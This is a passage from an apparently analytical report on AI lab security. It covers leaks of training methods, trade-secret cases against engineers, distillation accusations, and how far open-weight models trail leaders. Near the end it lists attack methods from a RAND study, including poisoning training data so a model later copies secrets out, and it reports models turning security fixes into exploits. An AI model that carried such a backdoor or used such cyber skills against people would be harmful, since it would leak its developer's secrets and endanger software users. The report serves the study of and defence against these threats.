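DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. Any OpenAI text in its training data would therefore have come from older models, which could have supplied worked solutions but not o1's way of reasoning. DeepSeek's statement doesn't cover the source of the examples used to fine-tune V3, some of which were reused for R1. The reused examples were for tasks such as writing and translation, however, and R1-Zero had reached 77.9% without them.

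The remaining possibility is that somebody told DeepSeek's researchers the method. Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied these researchers' careers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. According to the Hoover Institution, which published the study, they could establish the backgrounds of 201 people, of whom 171 were affiliated with Chinese universities or research institutes at the time and 15 with a US employer. Only 49 had ever held a research position in the United States, and Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of those with US ties had spent just one year there. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* reports that more than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work.

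So DeepSeek does not look like a company built by former employees of American labs. A later update, Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, suggests the American connection is somewhat more important. It counts 80 researchers with some US affiliation and finds that they are the most cited group. But what people learn at an American university is mostly public knowledge, and a year there some time ago would not have taught anyone how OpenAI trained o1.

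But career records are a poor way to detect a leak, because they show where people worked but not whom they talked to. An OpenAI employee could have described the method to a friend without either changing jobs, and a hacker who read the company's internal messages would not appear in the study.

DeepSeek's failed experiments are slightly better evidence. Early in the project, the team tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, an approach OpenAI had published research on, and found serious limitations. A team with o1's recipe would presumably have skipped whatever OpenAI had already ruled out. However, the only account of these experiments is DeepSeek's own, and they are also consistent with a leak that was partial or came late in the project.

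Nobody outside the two companies can rule any of this out. Nor can they confirm that DeepSeek rebuilt the same method, because OpenAI has not published its own. R1 matched o1's results in mathematics, but there may be several ways to get those results. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that DeepSeek didn't need a leak, because it had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm, enough chips and a public demonstration that the approach worked.

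### Insights that a product gives away

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's observability as how far outsiders can detect or infer it from the system's behavior or other external signs. Anybody who used o1-preview could see that it thought before answering, but a subtle trick that makes training more stable may leave no trace in the finished model.

An insight's shelf life here means how long it stays valuable to the party that has it, before a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it. DeepSeek got reinforcement learning for reasoning to work within about four months of o1-preview's release. It then published its version, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential".

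The more outsiders can observe about a training method, the sooner they can rebuild it, and neither an air gap nor discreet employees can do much to prevent this. Even if every OpenAI employee had kept quiet, DeepSeek would still have had the announcement and the product. OpenAI could have kept the idea secret longer only by saying less about it or not selling o1, and a company that needs customers and investors will seldom want to do either.

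Protecting o1's weights still had some value. DeepSeek took 4.3 months, so if a thief had needed a month to put stolen weights to use, protecting them delayed DeepSeek by a little over three months, or by seven and a half using SemiAnalysis's figure. A thief could also have used the weights to generate as many raw chains of thought as it wanted. Even a group that couldn't afford large-scale reinforcement learning could have trained a good small model on those.

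Few developers could have done what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's own attempts with small models suggest that a group without a base model as good as V3 could have read the same announcement and made no progress. The main idea behind o1 was also simple enough to state in a sentence. When an advantage lies in hundreds of small engineering choices, a rival learns much less from seeing the product, and a former employee or a stolen codebase is correspondingly more useful.

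If a company keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can't observe it, so only staff, intruders or the company's own announcements would reveal that a new method works. Methods are therefore likely to stay secret longest for systems that a developer doesn't sell, which are also the easiest to keep behind an air gap.

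## Engineers who changed employers: Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta

A rival can learn a method from an employee even if the company keeps that method out of its products. Court records contain some of the few detailed public accounts of engineers accused of taking AI secrets. In the best documented case, Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages from Google while he was trying to start a company in China, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone.

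### Linwei Ding's notes

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI chips and on clustering, which lets thousands of chips train one model together. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop. On May 21, 2022, he converted 129 of these files to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. The government claimed that 2,425 of those pages contained a total of 105 trade secrets.

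The secrets concerned hardware and the software that runs it. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, lists the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The department's *Superseding Indictment* calls one of these programs the "brain" of Google's data centers because it assigns tasks to the machines. The press release doesn't mention model weights or any model's training recipe.

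An air gap around Google's weights would not have protected these files, which were on an intranet that engineers used for everyday work. The files could still have helped someone rebuild a model. DeepSeek had to write its own software to coordinate the chips that trained V3, and a team that knew how Google handles such problems could probably save some weeks or months. But much of the material was about Google's own chips, so a company using Nvidia's would have had to adapt it.

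Chinese employers and investors were not especially impressed by Ding's experience. From 2021 to early 2022 a recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. Meituan thought he had too little experience developing graphics processors. Another company worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure. In June 2022 a startup called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. In April 2023 he and Rongshu's chairman tried to raise $5 million to $8 million for a cluster-management business. Sinovation Ventures turned them down and wanted more detail about the implementation. Ding already had hundreds of Google's documents in his personal account by then, but either he was afraid to use them or they didn't contain what the investor wanted.

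Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which promised to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, took a 7% stake. In November 2023 he told its investors that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build systems of tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding opened the notes after uploading them, though they said he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before resigning. They also alleged that he sent MiraclePlus a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own. An expert witness for the defense thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, so we can't tell how far Zhisuan would have got. His lawyers say the company is now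 defunct.

### Verdict, sentence and appeals

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of this intent or knowledge but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026).

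Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

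Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's claim that Zhisuan took part in or benefited from "significant theft" of trade secrets. No court has ruled on that accusation. China's commerce ministry denied that stolen secrets had anything to do with the country's progress in AI.

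Google took 19 months to discover the uploads. Its software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's copying and pasting removed the labels the software looks for. In early December 2023 an investigator questioned him about 66 files, had him sign a statement that he had deleted them, and closed the case. Google discovered the other files only after an outsider reported his presentation in Beijing.

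An engineer who copied the same files as Ding but didn't advertise might never have been caught. If Ding had only learned the material and resigned, Google's logs would have contained nothing suspicious. Prosecutions therefore probably undercount stolen documents, and they miss almost everything that people remember or mention in conversation.

### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI has accused a former engineer of taking something much closer to a training recipe. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also claimed that he had admitted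 the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

The court issued a temporary restraining order against Li on September 2, 2025. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and his lawyer accepted that there would be an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order is meant to prevent harm while the case continues and doesn't establish that Li stole anything.

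Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had poached its employees and encouraged them to bring source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, she acknowledged that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees".

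xAI's second attempt centered on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had shown neither that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets nor that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She also considered it routine for employers to ask candidates about their past work. xAI appealed the following month, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

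Lin was ruling on whether xAI's complaint described a legal wrong by OpenAI. She didn't have to examine how OpenAI trains its models, so the dismissal is weak evidence that no xAI know-how reached OpenAI. Even a trial might not have settled that. The law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that proving OpenAI had used a stolen secret would have been among the hardest parts of the case.

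The models don't support xAI's story very well. GPT-5 followed Grok 4 by about a month, which is very little time to learn a rival's methods and train a large model with them. OpenAI also roughly matched Grok 4 with far less compute, which would be unlikely if it had depended on xAI's methods. OpenAI could still have learned something useful about post-training, which is quicker to redo than the main training run.

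### Meta's recruits

Companies can also acquire a rival's experience by openly hiring its staff. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025. That June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new research group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that such offers were limited to a few senior roles.

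At the end of the month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 recruits in a memo that news outlets published. Most came from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, who had helped create the o1 series. DeepSeek had published its own version of o1's training method five months earlier, so Meta could already have read about the main idea. Bansal could add experience of making it work, and perhaps knowledge of OpenAI's next plans. His move would have been a serious leak if the method had still been secret.

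Very high pay doesn't show that an employer is buying secrets. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Deitke had made his name at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes most of its work, so he had few secrets to bring, and Meta presumably wanted his ability. A company that wanted only a few facts from a rival's engineer would not need to employ them for four years.

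Some people also return to a company they left. In January 2026, two founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup with many former OpenAI employees, rejoined OpenAI. They had taken their OpenAI experience to the startup and could bring back whatever they learned there.

It is very hard to tell how much the recruits' knowledge improved Meta's later models. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, had a new relationship with a data company and could read everything its competitors published. Talented researchers would have helped even if they had forgotten every detail of their old jobs. Companies also tend to recruit most aggressively when they have fallen behind, and they would be changing other things at the same time.

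The timing of model releases also doesn't help much in identifying what a recruit contributed. Training a very large model takes months, so a recruit's advice about the main training run would seldom produce results quickly, though advice about post-training could produce them sooner. By the time a new flagship model is ready, dozens of other people have contributed to it, and nobody outside the company can trace an improvement to one person's insight.

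### What an engineer may take along

While Ding was preparing to join Rongshu, its chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's intranet and whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were covered but "knowledge is not" once a person leaves the job. Memorizing a secret doesn't remove its protection, so Ding was wrong if he meant that it does, but his answer was close to how the rules work in practice.

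American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't protect an engineer's general skill, even if the engineer gained it at the company's expense. A file of Google's cluster designs is clearly protected, but knowing how to recognize a training run that is about to fail probably isn't. A remembered learning-rate schedule or the knowledge that an approach failed may or may not be protected, and the former employer would have trouble proving that anyone had used it.

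Proof matters because the new employer is liable only for its own conduct. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* cites a California decision that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation. Courts won't infer use just because people moved to similar jobs. But an engineer who copies files can go to prison even if no competitor benefits, as Ding's case shows. The law therefore does more to discourage people from taking documents than to discourage companies from asking new hires questions.

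California, where Google, OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters, makes nearly all non-compete clauses void, so an engineer can leave one company and immediately join its closest rival. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. The former employer needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret.

British courts are more willing to enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable in length and scope. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was using such clauses to stop some staff in Britain from working for competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year. DeepMind kept paying them during that time, an arrangement known as garden leave.

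### When the insight is out of date

A year can be longer than the useful life of an AI method. Suppose a company gets a new training method working in January and starts selling a model trained with it in July. A rival studies the product and works out the method by November, about as quickly as DeepSeek did after o1-preview. An engineer who joins the rival before November can give it the method early. The table shows how many months early, depending on when the engineer resigns and how long he or she has to wait before joining.

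| Engineer resigns in | No leave | Six months' leave | Twelve months' leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, when the method first works | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| April | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| July, when the model goes on sale | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Six months' leave removes most of the benefit here, and twelve months' leave removes all of it. Leave works less well for methods that outsiders can't observe. If the rival was two years from discovering the method when the engineer resigned, hiring the engineer after a year's leave would still save it a year. The engineer's general skill loses little value during leave, although it may count for less if the field has moved on to new techniques.

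Garden leave also only stops people from working for a competitor. They can still describe a method to a friend, and a dissatisfied engineer on leave has plenty of time to do so. A company that relies on garden leave has to trust its former staff to keep quiet, much as a Californian company has to trust them not to take documents.

When leave delays a leak, it makes isolating the weights more useful. Isolation delays the hypothetical rival that needs nine months to rebuild a model by eight months if the rival gets the recipe on the day the model is finished. That delay grows to 20 months if the engineer who brings the recipe must first wait a year and the rival can't learn it any other way.

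## How far open-weight developers trail, and the part played by distillation

Lawsuits seldom reveal whether the methods an engineer took to a rival helped it catch up. Comparing models shows more, because a follower's progress reflects everything it has learned from the leader's former employees, published papers, the leader's products and its own research. Most comparisons use open-weight models, since anyone can test them. The best of these used to come from Meta, but since 2025 most have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

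The lag also limits how much lead isolating the weights can buy.

### Backward- and forward-looking gaps

"Six months behind" can mean two things, as the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. If both improve steadily:

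**backward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ leader's gain per year**

**forward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ follower's gain per year**

Suppose the leader's model scores 160 and gains 20 points a year, while the follower's scores 150 and gains 12. The leader passed 150 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower needs ten months to reach 160, so the forward-looking gap is ten months. If the follower stole the leader's weights today, it would save those ten months, minus the time needed to get the model running. But nearly all published figures give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one requires a forecast.

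In practice, scores jump whenever a company releases a model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five to eight months behind at release, depending on which of the two we compare it with.

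Epoch AI measures the lag for every day of a period and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag from January 1 to May 28, 2026, was four months.

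This test favors open-weight developers. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Estimates from three to eight months

Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight developers have recently fallen slightly further behind on its index. It finds a longer lag between countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and a range of 4 to 14 months. Part of the difference is probably that Meta's Llama models count as open-weight but not as Chinese.

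Two government bodies have made their own measurements. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI tested models on software engineering, cyber, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and some of the test questions were unpublished. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. In July, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

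*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

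Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. A September test of visual reasoning using photos of furniture assembly showed a lag of about seven months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers take half as long to match each generation of closed models as the one before. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to DeepSeek's updated R1. In the present era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

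That trend depends heavily on which models they pair. In the first era, open-weight developers needed nearly 20 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting from November 2022, but DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after seven. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If we use GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.2 as the models to beat, the times are 7, 8.5 and 6 months, which don't show a halving.

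Leaders also release models more often now. OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. A follower 4.8 months behind is therefore about three releases behind, whereas 8.5 months used to mean about two.

| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2023–2025 | 3 |
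| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
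| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the gap at a steady six months or so and expected it to stay between six and nine. He builds open models and would presumably like the gap to be smaller. Most 2026 estimates fall between four and eight months, and they differ on whether the gap is shrinking.

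### Benchmarks that followers choose

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and it seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see.

Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber skills, biology or very long texts. An index from the company Artificial Analysis also favors agent tasks and short coding problems, and K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on it. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

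The British and American institutes then tested K3 on tasks that Moonshot had left out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none. On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models. It still did better than GLM-5.2.

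DeepSeek V4 Pro is an even clearer case. It trailed American models by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but by eight months on CAISI's. It scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 100%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A company can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on similar tasks, and trailing developers seem to do this more. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

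Some evaluation methods make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not tune its setup for these models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Evaluators also switch off the safeguards on closed models to measure what those models can do. Ordinary customers can't, so an attacker may get more help from an open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that refuses.

### Models the leaders keep back

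Comparisons of released models leave out whatever the leading developers haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on April 7. scaling01 estimates it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, far above K3. Counting Mythos Preview wouldn't change K3's backward-looking gap, because the closed models that K3 matched date from well before it.

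It does change the forward-looking gap. At its own rate of progress, Moonshot would reach 161 on December 23, 2026, 8.6 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The trend for all Chinese models gives March 7, 2027, 11 months after the launch. Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year, including Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's 13.8.

If a thief had copied the weights on February 24 and needed a month to get them running, the thief would have had the model in late March, 9 to 11 months before a Chinese developer was expected to match it. Isolating the weights would then have protected a lead about twice as long as the usual four to six months. This estimate is rough because the score of 161 was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Anthropic's staff may have had an earlier version of the model in February.

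### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on the answers of a rival's model, lets trailing developers learn from a leader without its weights or staff, and air-gapping the weights does not prevent it. In the original technique, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so their version is cruder.

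In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers in a February 12 memo to the US House committee on competition with China, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected that these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

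DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. DeepSeek's earlier denial about OpenAI's output covered only V3's base model and did not mention Claude.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee in April that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the counts are Anthropic's own. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, in partial support of its claims, said account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said it detected MiniMax's distillation while it was under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

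AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the total down by company. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggested.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

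For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to teach smaller models to reason. MiniMax's total from Claude is more than 30 times that and could have made a real difference. DeepSeek's total from Claude is less than half of those 4 billion tokens, so Claude's answers probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress, unless Anthropic missed most of the exchanges. Even MiniMax's 130 billion tokens are under 1% of the text that DeepSeek's V3 trained on. Distillation on this scale can improve post-training, but a trailing developer still has to build its own base model.

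### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Lambert thinks the size of the gap is likely due in large part to open-weight developers constantly distilling the strongest commercial models. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns mainly from its own attempts at a task. If so, developers need practice environments and the computing power to use them, and a stronger model's answers can't replace either.

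Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that far behind could invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or distill the leader's models. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute invent faster, since experiments need compute too. Copying helps, but the leaders can copy back, especially from companies that publish their weights. Distillation seems the most promising, and Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

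The evidence for that guess is thin, as Epoch AI admits. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, their results depended on their size and on the test. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics benchmark and 71.5% on difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on the mathematics and 49.1% on the science. A developer that distills a leader's model may therefore appear closest to the leader on tests that require only a narrow skill.

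Followers can also make rapid progress when there is nothing to distill. In 2020 DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but explained its design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a system that scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

Training methods can also spread through conversation. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley tell friends the latest technical secrets of their models, and that this is accepted as a trade. He gives no examples, and such talk would mainly help other American companies. He says Chinese developers learn a lot from one another because they publish so much.

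Comparing cyber skills with other skills might help separate these explanations. American companies put safeguards on the versions they sell, so a follower can collect fewer useful answers about hacking than about mathematics. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly on the cyber tests. If that were generally true, followers should trail further in cyber than elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimates fit this, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber and four in general ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the other way, with a lag of four months in cyber and six overall. So this comparison doesn't settle how much of followers' ability comes from distillation.

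If followers depend on distillation, they will fall further behind when leaders stop selling their best models, and keeping those models' weights on air-gapped systems will protect a longer lead. If followers rely mostly on their own research and on training methods they hear about, withdrawing a model from sale will slow them less.

### Whether weight security matters when rivals are close

If a rival trails by four to eight months and needs a month to put stolen weights to use, theft would gain it three to seven months. A company could reasonably decide that preventing that isn't worth the cost and delay of an air gap. This is the strongest support for the objection in these figures, and it doesn't depend on how the followers catch up.

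But a few months may also be valuable to people outside the company. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If someone had stolen and published those models' weights, defenders would have lost that preparation time. Models well behind the leaders can already do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

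Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, argues that security still matters even if China has caught up. She co-leads a task force that wants American AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level, which is meant to protect against a state that makes them a priority target. Her main worry about close rivals is sabotage. She expects progress to accelerate once AI systems do much of AI research, and two countries at nearly the same level would then each have a strong reason to disrupt the other. A leader attacked at that moment might never recover. She adds that other states with strong cyber forces would have their own reasons to attack, whatever China had achieved.

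Leaks through people don't weaken this argument, because a saboteur does harm whether or not anyone can rebuild the model. They may strengthen it, since Thiergart notes that stolen methods help an attacker choose what to damage. But she doesn't estimate how long a company would need to recover, saying only that it could take days, weeks or months.

If an intruder only deleted the weights, the company could restore them from an offline copy within days. Hidden changes to the training data would be much worse, because every later copy of the weights would carry the damage and the company might have to train the model again. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 145 days on 100,000 chips, which is longer than the four-month lead that Epoch AI measured, so a leader that had to repeat one could fall behind a rival that had stolen nothing. An air gap makes this kind of attack harder to carry out remotely,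 but the training data still has to come in from outside, and somebody has to check it.

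## Containing what staff know: RAND's 2026 security levels for insights

The objection to air gaps assumes that a company can't stop its insights from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined that assumption in a report RAND published on July 20, 2026. They think companies can make leaks much less likely with fairly ordinary measures. Keeping insights from the most capable states, however, would change how researchers work and travel, and possibly where they live.

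### How the team drew up the levels

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each matched to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attacker classes for insights. They range from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state that puts 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation.

The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for each class of attacker and how well various defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to see where a level was too weak or stricter than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

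The resulting list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which come from the earlier work on weights. These are the six new ones:

- learning insights from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing someone out in conversation without revealing why
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding microphones or cameras inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

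All but the last work because an insight can be short enough to say aloud or read off a screen.

The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means most of them thought an attack was possible, and is only weak evidence of how often it happens. The team didn't publish the individual scores, so readers can't check how much the experts disagreed about any one method.

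### Former employees and casual conversation

The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit what former employees know. Attacks like this depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. A former employee may not realize that something they learned there is secret, and may mention it to a new colleague without meaning harm.

Elicitation works well on researchers because they are used to discussing their work. A spy at a conference dinner can ask the same questions as any curious colleague. Workshop participants thought even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

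The evidence for these two methods is mostly expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite one case under former employees, evidently Linwei Ding's, but he copied documents while he still worked at Google. They cite no case of elicitation. They have better evidence for reading over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

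### What staff would have to accept

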